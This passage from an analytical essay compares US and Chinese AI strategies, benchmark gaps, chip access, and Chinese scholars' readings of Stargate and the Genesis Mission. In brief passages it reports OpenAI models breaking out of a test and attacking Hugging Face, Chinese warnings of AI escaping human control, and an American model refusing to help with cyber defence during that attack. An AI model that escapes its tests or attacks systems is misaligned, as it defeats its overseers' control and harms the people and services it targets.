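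Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). Johnson says Beijing treats frontier research and diffusion as inseparable. In this account, diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy now, and frontier research keeps AGI within reach. If that is right, Beijing's wish to have AI in every factory isn't evidence that it doesn't want AGI. This is a good objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who rely heavily on the priority Beijing gives to adoption.

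Johnson's evidence is strongest for cities and provinces. In 2020 the city of Beijing, backed by the national science and education ministries, set up an institute for general AI to build agents with people's core mental abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. So parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research.

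Johnson has to infer much of what the national leadership intends on AGI. The 2017 plan mentions "general artificial intelligence" in a phrase about mathematical models and theory, though Johnson later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Xi didn't use it in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, but Johnson says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". The State Council's 2025 plan for AI Plus discusses AI agents and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), and Johnson concludes that the plan "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation.

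Some of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *tongyong* can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose". At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate *tongyong* large models with models for particular industries. The obvious meaning is general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but Johnson takes the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. A "general AI" competition in Anhui province attracted more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up locally, which looks more like regional development than a race to build AGI.

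Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai takes a position between the two. In *中美通向AGI的不同道路比较* (2026), an essay in a Tsinghua University collection, Lu writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly put forward AGI, but that the country is building the capability into industrial upgrading. In Lu's account, China approaches AGI mainly through applications rather than relying entirely on better frontier models. Lu agrees with Johnson that diffusion and AGI go together, but does not claim that the leadership has decided to race.

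China may not have settled on a single approach to AI. American Affairs describes three schools there. Some developers expect AGI to come from making language models bigger. Others think an AI must learn by acting in the physical world, through robots and self-driving cars. The most influential view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits go to whoever finds the best uses for it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 leaves room for all three. It mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan, and calls for both leadership in industrial applications and breakthroughs in basic theory.

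This seems the most accurate description of the leadership's aims. It does not amount to the race to AGI that Jacob Helberg described to Reuters in 2024, but a government that supports every route could concentrate on one fairly quickly.

### What the companies want

Chinese company heads are much less reserved. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself "a very plain idea".

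None of these people speaks for the government, and they have commercial reasons to make bold predictions. Alibaba sells computing power to AI developers, so when its chief executive predicts superintelligence, he is also predicting strong demand for what his company sells. The same caution applies to Sam Altman's statements about AGI.

Chinese and American developers may also mean different things by AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American official who hears a Chinese executive promise AGI may imagine a system that gives its owner a lasting military advantage, when the executive means one that does office work very well. Graylin thinks this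 difference may feed misperceptions on both sides. The blogger jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", though Wu is plainly an exception.

Kyle Chan's remark that the Chinese are not "AGI-pilled" therefore fits the leadership better than it fits these companies. The state and the companies are also less separate than they were. Graylin reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek and that the company's valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-term state support. DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, and it is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks AGI requires them.

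### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means AI that improves itself faster and faster, though jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

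The passage was deliberate. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published the part of the essay containing it as a separate article. Other Chinese institutions had been moving in the same direction. In September, the Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers had warned about (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the government's safety framework mentions that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

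In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could argue that China wasn't racing to AGI partly because Beijing's advisers doubted it was close. That argument was weaker by late 2026, when the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal was discussing AI that improves itself and escapes human control. People who take that possibility seriously have more reason to want such AI, or to want nobody to have it.

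But the essay doesn't show which of these the leadership wants. Qing Yuan names no AGI goal and does not call for a pause. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, early warning, emergency planning, keeping AI under human control and helping poorer countries. Much of the essay is about diplomacy, and it includes a complaint that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls. Beijing could publish all of this whether it was racing, choosing not to race, or trying to make Washington look irresponsible.

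An earlier commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), was clearer about slowing down. Zhong wrote it in July, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk but said the answer was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it. American critics of a pause say much the same.

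The *Qiushi* essay is also weak evidence of what Chinese developers do. In July Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities and that regulators still worried mainly about political content. Triolo, in the same publication, thought this was starting to change. The essay supports his view, but a warning from party theorists doesn't show that anyone at Moonshot has begun testing models differently.

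### How far behind the Chinese models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one index. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points. The best Chinese model scored 47 and came twelfth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng discusses the ranking in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026).

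In January the gap was only 4 points, according to 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). But Artificial Analysis changed its method in late October, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. It added tests of real software engineering, scientific research and harder reasoning. Questions the company keeps private now make up 60 per cent of the score, and complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent make up 55 per cent, with some counting as both.

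The new method matters because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it much more useful. According to Qi, the Kimi model that came twelfth would have come fourth under the old method. Qi considers the new test reasonable and thinks it exposed weaknesses that earlier tests missed.

However, some of the change came from the models themselves. The gap on the new index was 12 points at first, and it grew to 18 in a little over a month as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

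A growing gap in points doesn't necessarily mean that the follower has slowed down. If one side always reaches a given score a fixed time after the other, and the leader improves steadily, then

gap in points = delay in months × points the leader gains per month.

If the follower is six months behind and the leader gains one point a month, the gap is 6 points. If the leader speeds up to three points a month, the gap grows to 18 points, even though the follower is still six months behind. The American companies did speed up in November, but the Chinese score also barely moved. One month is too short to tell whether the delay is growing, because a single new model could change the answer.

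Other measurements from the second half of 2026 give very different impressions of the gap. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a still smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, measured the gap in time between open-weight and closed models, not between China and America, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

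| Measure | Date of the figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May |
| Performance, as reported by China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis index, new method | December 2026 | 18 points, or 28 per cent of the top score |
| Time for open models to match closed ones on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

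People can quote the second row to argue that China has nearly caught up, or the third to argue that export controls are working. A gap measured in time is easier to interpret because it gives some idea of how long an American lead would last if American companies stopped. By late November the outlook for China was worse, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible delay at up to nine months.

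All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. OpenAI has described one such model, which was involved in the Hugging Face attack, as more capable than its flagship.

#### Cost and use

Chinese models have a reputation for low prices, but they can cost more per task than American ones. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, wrote in September that they cost a fraction as much as comparable closed American models per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But a model that needs many more tokens to finish a task can cost the customer more overall. In December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost an average of $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored higher, at 57.

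The two countries' models also differ in how they can be used, because the leading Chinese ones are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed. During the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face asked an American model for help with cyber defence, but it refused, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. American Affairs points out that China became an industrial rival by selling good enough products at very low prices. If Beijing wants AI to be widely used, a six-month lag on a benchmark may not matter much to it.

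It may not reassure the Americans much either, because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, another open model from Zhipu, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

#### What the chip shortage does

The chip shortage slows China down, but Chinese companies have found ways around it. Developers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and adapting models to run on them takes engineers' time. So leading Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they rent through partners abroad. Triolo mentions allegations that Moonshot used such chips in Southeast Asia. Chips are also smuggled into China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,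 cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth arrived this way through Malaysia.

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its Atlas 950 system connects up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one computer. Graylin expects this to help with training, at considerable expense, but to do less to reduce the cost of running models. Zhipu has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, so training without Nvidia is possible.

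The chip shortage matters more as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. 虎嗅 cites an estimate that a leading American developer has as much computing power as 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Chinese companies have saved computing power by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Qi reports that American companies are now trying to prevent this. If they succeed, Chinese developers will have to discover more on their own instead of learning it from American models.

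### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before. Politicians and business commentators called it a Sputnik moment. According to American Affairs, they overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but the reaction showed how complacent many Americans had become. They had assumed that China couldn't make breakthroughs without enough advanced chips, or that Chinese companies could only copy.

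Kimi K3 drew a similar reaction, although by then Washington had had eighteen months to get used to the idea. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It came first in a test of writing code for web pages. Bloomberg Intelligence said K3 showed that Zhipu's recent success had not been a one-off. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American policy had reached a "crucial crossroads", and an argument began over whether to restrict Chinese models.

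Both episodes seem to contradict the idea that Washington exaggerates China's AI programme. If officials are repeatedly surprised by how good Chinese models are, they must have underestimated how fast China moves.

This is largely right for January 2025. Two months earlier, the congressional commission that called for an AGI crash programme had cited industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Qi recalls that the gap shrank to a few months around the time of DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek had already released V3, an earlier and impressive model, in late 2024, so people who thought China was far behind had missed public evidence. They were not all Americans, since Alibaba's chairman had put the gap at two years or more.

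The case of K3 is weaker. Browne writes that it shocked the Trump administration but does not name any official who was shocked or say what that official had expected. Jervis also pointed out that a single outcome cannot show that a probability estimate was bad. And some of the shock may have been about K3's price, or about Moonshot giving it away, more than about its ability.

People also notice surprising Chinese gains more than surprising Chinese setbacks. The disappearance of Chinese models from the top ten in December caused some soul-searching in the Chinese technology press, but Washington is unlikely to treat it as an emergency. Yet it surprised anyone who had taken the summer's numbers as a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap between the two countries fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, and a straight line through those two points would have China catching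 up in August.

Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, thinks Americans tend to see the country as "10-feet-tall". According to Browne, Hass argues that this has caused wild swings in policy and a growing sense of fatalism. Estimates of China's speed seem to swing too. Before R1, many Americans thought China was further behind than it was, and in the summer of 2026 it was easy to believe that China was about to overtake the United States.

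### Overrating the state and underrating the engineers

Officials who overestimate Chinese coordination can underestimate Chinese engineers as a result. If they think the state runs everything, they will watch the ministries, the national plans and the companies Beijing favours. In 2024 that meant watching Baidu and Alibaba, which made it easy to miss DeepSeek, a small company that had grown out of a hedge fund. They may also assume that people who work under orders don't have original ideas, which is close to the old belief that Chinese companies can only copy.

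They may also misjudge what a lack of coordination does to speed. Suppose that twelve companies each have a 10 per cent chance of producing an outstanding model this year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 per cent.

A single state project with a 30 per cent chance would be three times as likely to succeed as any one of these companies, but much less likely than the group. The group's real advantage is smaller than in this example, because the companies' chances are not independent. They all face the same chip shortage and learn from each other's published work. But the example shows why an uncoordinated programme can be fast, and why its successes tend to come from companies that few outsiders were watching. Gul describes China as having "a rotating cast of dozens" of strong AI developers, compared with three American champions. The number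 of Chinese developers may be falling, since Graylin saw far fewer models on display in Shanghai in 2026 than the year before.

An official who believes that Beijing centrally controls Chinese AI can take any good Chinese model as confirmation of a master plan, even a model the planners didn't expect. Johnson cites R1 and Wu's remarks about superintelligence as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But R1 was the work of DeepSeek, a private company that Beijing had not picked out, and the state became a part-owner only after the company had succeeded. Wu was describing Alibaba's goals.

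## What Beijing believes about America's programme

Chinese scholars who advise the state often describe American AI as a national effort that Washington organises partly to hold China back. Other Chinese experts, some of them at least as well placed, think Washington is too divided to organise such an effort. Outsiders know much less about what Chinese policymakers believe than about what American policymakers believe, because Chinese leaders hardly ever explain in public how they think American AI works.

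### How outsiders infer what leaders think

China's intelligence agencies publish nothing like the American agencies' yearly threat assessment, and senior Chinese officials rarely give reporters background interviews about their fears. Researchers have to rely on other kinds of evidence, ranked here by how close they are to the decisions, closest first.

| Kind of evidence | Link to the people who decide | Main weakness |
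|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and official documents | Leaders give or approve them | Leaders also use them to influence foreign governments and lower officials |
| Studies that a ministry commissions | The ministry chose the broad subject | Outsiders can't tell who read them or agreed |
| Digests on official websites | Officials are likely readers | Many only relay foreign opinion |
| Articles by scholars at state institutes and universities | Some of the authors brief officials | Authors may be seeking funding, promotion or foreign readers |
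| Interviews with Chinese experts | Depends on the expert | Few, and mostly second-hand |

Official documents are better evidence of whether Beijing thinks Washington is hostile than of whether it thinks Washington is coordinated. In November 2026, *Qiushi* complained that "certain countries" kept imposing export controls. Those controls were a real policy, and someone can object to them and still think that the White House, Congress and Nvidia want different things.

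The most direct claim about what Chinese leaders believe comes from American intelligence agencies, which wrote in 2025 that Beijing sees a "whole-of-government" campaign to contain China. The agencies have secret sources that scholars lack, so the claim deserves some weight. But they write as if Beijing had a single view, the habit Jervis warned about, and Chinese officials may well disagree among themselves.

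Diplomacy also affects what Chinese scholars publish. In May 2026 the two presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. A month later *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, opened by calling for the two countries to work together. Scholars at such centres now have a reason to describe American policy gently, whatever they think of it.

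Nobody seems to have published a survey or interview study asking Chinese officials how coordinated they think American AI is. The Union of Concerned Scientists did talk with Chinese experts in Tokyo, and concluded that Chinese progress was following American restrictions, as it had in other industries. That conclusion is about the effects of American policy and doesn't show who the experts thought was running American AI.

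### A Chinese account of Stargate

The best available evidence is a paper from a project that China's science ministry commissioned. In April 2025, *Challenge and Enlightenment of the US "Stargate Project"* (Li and Yang, 2025) analysed Stargate, a private venture to build data centres in the United States that President Trump had announced at the White House in January. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main state research body. The ministry had asked for research on how to build a national system of science planning, so the paper doesn't show that anyone there wanted to know about Stargate in particular or accepted the paper's analysis.

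Li and Yang know that Stargate is privately funded and name Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank as the funders. Yet they call it an important part of America's overall AI strategy and a long-term plan to keep the United States ahead. They say its central research goal is AGI and that it explicitly aims to compete with China and limit Chinese influence in AI. They also describe features of a government programme, including cooperation between agencies, a special body to audit the spending, a framework for AI ethics and a list of priority industries. Most of these features would be of little use to a group of companies building data centres.

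Li and Yang write that the project emphasises "concentrating strength to do big things", a stock phrase the Chinese Communist Party uses for its own way of running large projects. They are applying it to an American business deal, so they may be mirror-imaging, as Arthur Compton did in 1942.

On aim, they are closer to the truth. OpenAI does want to build AGI, whatever the American government wants.

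#### The overlap with an American proposal

Several features that Li and Yang attribute to Stargate closely match proposals that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in November 2024, when it called for a Manhattan-style project for AGI. Congress has not adopted the project. MeriTalk reported the proposals on contracts and defence priority at the time, and The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project style AGI program to outpace China* also covered the proposal on board seats.

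| Li and Yang's description of Stargate | The commission's proposals |
|---|---|
| AGI is the central goal | A programme to race to AGI and acquire it |
| Multiyear contracting authority, so that companies dare to invest for the long term | Broad multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies |
| The same priority as defence projects | A "DX" rating, the top grade for defence orders |
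| Limits on foreign investors' board seats in key industries | No board seats for Chinese investors |

There may be one more match, on infrastructure. Li and Yang write that the United States plans to simplify data-centre permits because energy infrastructure is holding back the training of large models. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had also talked about infrastructure bottlenecks. This match is weaker because many people in Washington were complaining about power and permits by then.

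Li and Yang do not cite the commission. Their 12 references are all Chinese and none is about Stargate. The part of the paper that describes the venture has no references, so readers cannot trace where the details came from. Li and Yang, or a Chinese article they relied on, probably mixed up the commission's proposal with Stargate. Any one of these features could have come from somewhere else, but all of them together are hard to explain by chance. This is an inference from the overlap, and neither author has confirmed it.

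Stargate and the commission's proposed project were certainly separate. Stargate's backers announced it on 21 January 2025, and two weeks later Axios reported that the commission still wanted Congress to set up the proposed project. Li and Yang may have been using "Stargate" as a loose name for the general direction of American policy, but they still presented advice to the American government as something it was already doing.

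The word "commission" may have contributed to the error, because China's National Development and Reform Commission has real power, while the U.S.-China commission can only advise. This is a guess, but it would fit Jervis's account of how such errors arise.

Li and Yang also conflate the Biden and Trump administrations' policies. They describe the chip export rule of 13 January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and put China in the lowest, and then write that Stargate tightened the controls further. But the outgoing Biden administration issued that rule, and Stargate is a data-centre venture with no power over exports. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, a month after the paper came out.

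#### The advice to Beijing

Li and Yang advise China to adopt the American model, as they understand it. They want the state to pool the resources of government, companies, universities and research institutes, and to spend a larger share of its budget on basic AI research. They also recommend more private investment, help for small companies, recruitment of foreign talent and international cooperation. Most of this is ordinary Chinese science policy, which they could have recommended without mentioning Stargate.

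They also had an interest in finding an organised American rival, because the Academy does a great deal of state-funded research and such a rival is a good argument for more of it. American AI companies have made much the same argument about China. Whatever the motive, the paper's claims about Stargate do not check out.

### The Genesis Mission as a second Manhattan Project

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI, federal data and government supercomputers for scientific research. A month later a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis in Chinese, and an English summary followed in January. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project", citing its "policy intensity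 and organizational scale".

The programme had barely begun, so they were judging the scale of an executive order. But much of their wording is about intentions. They write that the United States is attempting to combine data, computing power, talent and institutions, not that it has succeeded.

The American government had compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project before the Fudan group did, and had called it the largest gathering of federal scientific resources since Apollo. If the Fudan group overestimated the programme, it did so partly by believing American publicity. CIA analysts had also believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, although Khrushchev was lying and the White House was probably just exaggerating.

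The comparison also has a particular meaning in Chinese debates about science policy. Li and Yu (2023), two other researchers at Fudan, discuss China's whole-nation system. Their examples of the older version are Chinese programmes, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, and two foreign ones, the Manhattan and Apollo projects. They say such projects typically had a single clear goal, a person or organisation plainly responsible for it, and managers who did not have to worry about cost.

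So Chinese scholars already had a category for big American state projects, and they regarded it as respectable. When a Chinese scholar calls something a Manhattan Project, it may mean only that the Americans are doing what China does for its own priorities, whereas an American usually means an emergency. If Li and Yu's three features are the test, the Fudan group would need to show much more than cooperation among many agencies.

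#### "National mobilisation" as a general description

Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), apply the idea to all of American AI policy. They argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a tool for national development, whereas Trump treats it as a form of both national and personal power. In a section headed "national mobilisation", they say the administration pursues this by taking authority from the states, making federal agencies work together, and drawing companies into carrying out national strategy.

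Cai and Wang call the whole-of-government approach a prominent feature of American policymaking. American intelligence agencies had used almost the same words about China in 2025. Both descriptions could be correct, since both governments can coordinate their agencies.

Cai and Wang's evidence for the fusion of state and business is mixed. They cite the administration's hiring from technology companies, including Helberg, who became a senior State Department official, but this shows companies influencing the government at least as much as the reverse. They write that companies provide Stargate's $500 billion while the government helps with land permits, energy and diplomacy, yet they conclude that the two sides invest jointly and share the risks. They also discuss the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected in March 2026 to the armed forces using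 its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Cai and Wang take this as a sign of how much Trump values power, but the company's ability to refuse fits poorly with their claim of fusion.

They report that legislators in 45 American states introduced 1,561 AI bills in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2024. In their account, Trump wants central control because the country doesn't yet have it.

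These two pieces are less independent than they look. Cai and Wang cite the Fudan analysis as their source for comparing Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and Wang Yibo's name is on both.

### Chinese writers who see disunity

The clearest Chinese rejection of the comparison with the Manhattan Project comes from Li Yan, who heads technology and cyber security research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Foreign specialists generally link the organisation to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) calls the comparison "little more than a political rallying point".

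Part of the argument is about technology. The Manhattan Project worked in secret during a war towards one goal, which scientists could reach by solving a limited set of physical and engineering problems. AI improves through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, while people and ideas move between countries. Li Yan thinks anyone who tries to control the whole course of AI research from one national platform probably underestimates how decentralised innovation is.

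Li Yan also sees obstacles in American government. The administration has cut federal research money while announcing a project that needs steady funding for years, and Trump's time in office is limited. The power grid is old, and some regions are short of electricity. Li also doubts that agencies, national laboratories, private universities and technology companies will willingly share their core data and intellectual property.

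This account is sceptical of American coordination but not of American intentions. Trump's order names no rival, yet Li Yan says it is clearly aimed at China. Li Yan also writes that "the U.S." has realised that restricting chips is not enough and that AI for science is the missing piece, as though the whole country agreed.

*America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a December commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin Global, describes American AI as driven by the market, with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in the lead. It lists poor policy coordination and fragmented regulation among America's weaknesses. It treats Genesis as a recent turn towards the kind of national mobilisation that Americans had long criticised in China, which fits with the view that American AI had not been centrally run before.

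Chinese officials can find accounts of American disunity on their own government's websites. *卡托研究所解析特朗普政府的 AI 政策框架*, a document on a Shanghai government site, relays "for reference" an analysis by Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government. Its introduction explains that American states are passing different laws on privacy, child safety and algorithms, and that the federal government has no unified AI legislation, so an official who relied on it would not think that Washington controlled all AI policy.

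### Finding a plan in American policy

Even Chinese scholars who know how divided American policy is sometimes describe its results as the product of a plan. Xiao (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, says the Trump administration is moving towards a more open, market-driven and lightly regulated AI sector, yet calls Stargate "a large-scale national initiative". Xiao also lists data-centre investments by Meta, Microsoft and a Dubai property company, and writes that they all aim at a "high-capacity national computation network" for the United States. But Meta and Microsoft are competitors, each building data centres for its own business. Those data centres may add up to something like a national network without anyone having planned one.

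Lu Chuanying, whose essay on AGI takes a middle position on China's own aims, similarly reads a strategy into American chip export policy. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, recount how Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July in return for about 15 per cent of the revenue. They see a tactical loosening that takes market share from Huawei, lets Washington track the chips, and brings in money, where an American critic might see indecision. Some American officials do defend the sales on such grounds, so this reading is not baseless, but it makes a reversal look planned, much as Jervis would have predicted.

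Elsewhere in the same article, Lu and Cai acknowledge the constraints on American policy. They say a small and highly concentrated group shapes Trump's AI policy but can't turn its bold talk directly into policy. Despite the administration's attacks on regulation, for example, the White House budget office kept some of the rules on managing AI risks in federal agencies. Lu and Cai expect tension between businesses that want open markets, economic nationalists who want protection, and security officials who want control. They also warn that in military AI, each country mistakes the other's defensive steps for offensive ones.

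They get some facts wrong in ways that make American policy look more continuous or further advanced than it is. They credit the Trump administration with tightening "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. They also date a Pentagon plan for joint command systems to 2025 and say that it made large language models central to rapid decisions, but the Pentagon announcement they cite is from March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may have meant a later plan and cited the wrong page, but a reader in Beijing would still get an exaggerated idea of what the Pentagon had decided.

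Chinese military writers were crediting American policy with foresight years earlier. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* quotes Wang Li, who works for a state-owned defence electronics company and wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers had "laid out a series of research plans in advance" to widen the gap with their opponents. The most cited of the 140 articles in that study is about AlphaGo and its military uses. AlphaGo came from a London company owned by Google, and the American military had not requested it. Chinese writers could reasonably see military uses for a commercial program without believing that the Pentagon was behind it.

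### Does Beijing overrate American coordination?

The first premise of the argument about mutual misperception therefore holds only in part for China. These scholars mostly agree that the United States leads in AI and that its government is trying to keep China behind. Those beliefs about speed and aggression are not necessarily mistaken. The scholars disagree about coordination, and some contradict themselves. Their views do not establish what Xi Jinping or the science minister thinks.

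These writers may disagree partly because they had different readers in mind. Li Yan and Xiao wrote in English for China-US Focus, which has many foreign readers, and had some reason to make the United States seem less formidable. Li and Yang wrote in Chinese for a ministry's research project and had a reason to make it seem more formidable. But the intended readers don't explain everything, because the digest of American disunity is in Chinese on a government website, and the Fudan group published its Manhattan comparison in English as well.

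It is also unclear whether Chinese experts think the United States is better coordinated than China, which would be the strongest sign that each country overestimates the other. Li and Yang come closest to this view, since they want China to learn from America how to concentrate its resources. Caixin Global's commentary instead describes China's state bodies and local governments as quick to carry out national goals, and the United States as struggling to coordinate its policies. Many American officials would agree on both points.

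## How centrally American AI development is run

Li Yan, the Chinese researcher who dismissed the comparison with the Manhattan Project as a rallying point, describes American AI more accurately than the scholars who see a national mobilisation. Private companies build the leading American models and most of the data centres, and they decide what to train and how fast. The government can forbid them to sell to China and is becoming a bigger customer. Since September 2026 it has also had safety promises from the companies, but it can't enforce them.

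### Stargate

Stargate is a private company set up to build data centres for OpenAI. When OpenAI announced it on 21 January 2025, the plan was to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first owners were OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that was the only one of the four backed by a state. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

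The American government took no stake in Stargate. Trump hosted the announcement at the White House and promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun under Biden.

The next day Elon Musk wrote that Stargate's backers didn't "actually have the money", which Sam Altman denied. Musk was then leading a cost-cutting drive for Trump and also owned OpenAI's competitor xAI. An adviser to Roosevelt would probably not have owned a competitor to the Manhattan Project or publicly claimed that it lacked money.

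### The Genesis Mission

The government does run the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order Trump signed on 24 November 2025, called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department was to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to work on a list of national problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips.

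The order splits leadership between the energy secretary, who is responsible for the work inside the department, and the president's science adviser, who provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The adviser does this mainly by convening "relevant and interested agencies" and helping them align their programmes, as far as the law permits. In running the Manhattan Project, Groves did not depend on agencies choosing to take part.

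Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic joined as partners, but their precise role was still undefined when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, analysed the order in *The Genesis Mission*. The department has since created a consortium to act as a "single, coordinated access point" for members and their resources, according to the University of Washington.

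#### The money

The order brought no new money, because only Congress can approve federal spending. In seven places it makes some or all of the work depend on available funds. CSIS expected the department to pay for the platform from existing resources, taking money from some research programmes and computer time from some scientists.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to AI research by July 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, this included more than $250 million from the Energy Department's budget for research awards. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion after that. In October the Energy Department announced another $159 million in second-phase awards, as Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum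 computing initiatives*.

The partners' contributions are harder to value. They came to more than $800 million in July and $2.5 billion by November, but the later figure consists of AI tools and computing resources. Google's $40 million, for example, was in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for a model. Such credits probably cost the company giving them less than their list price.

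At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output. The same share of today's output, which is a little over $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion a year. The $5 billion for Genesis is a small fraction of that, even if the agencies spent it all in one year. Private AI spending is much closer to a wartime scale. The four largest companies have announced $650 billion for 2026, about 2 per cent of American output, though some of it will go abroad.

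#### Results so far

The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies taking part. A call for proposals in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The department also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year.

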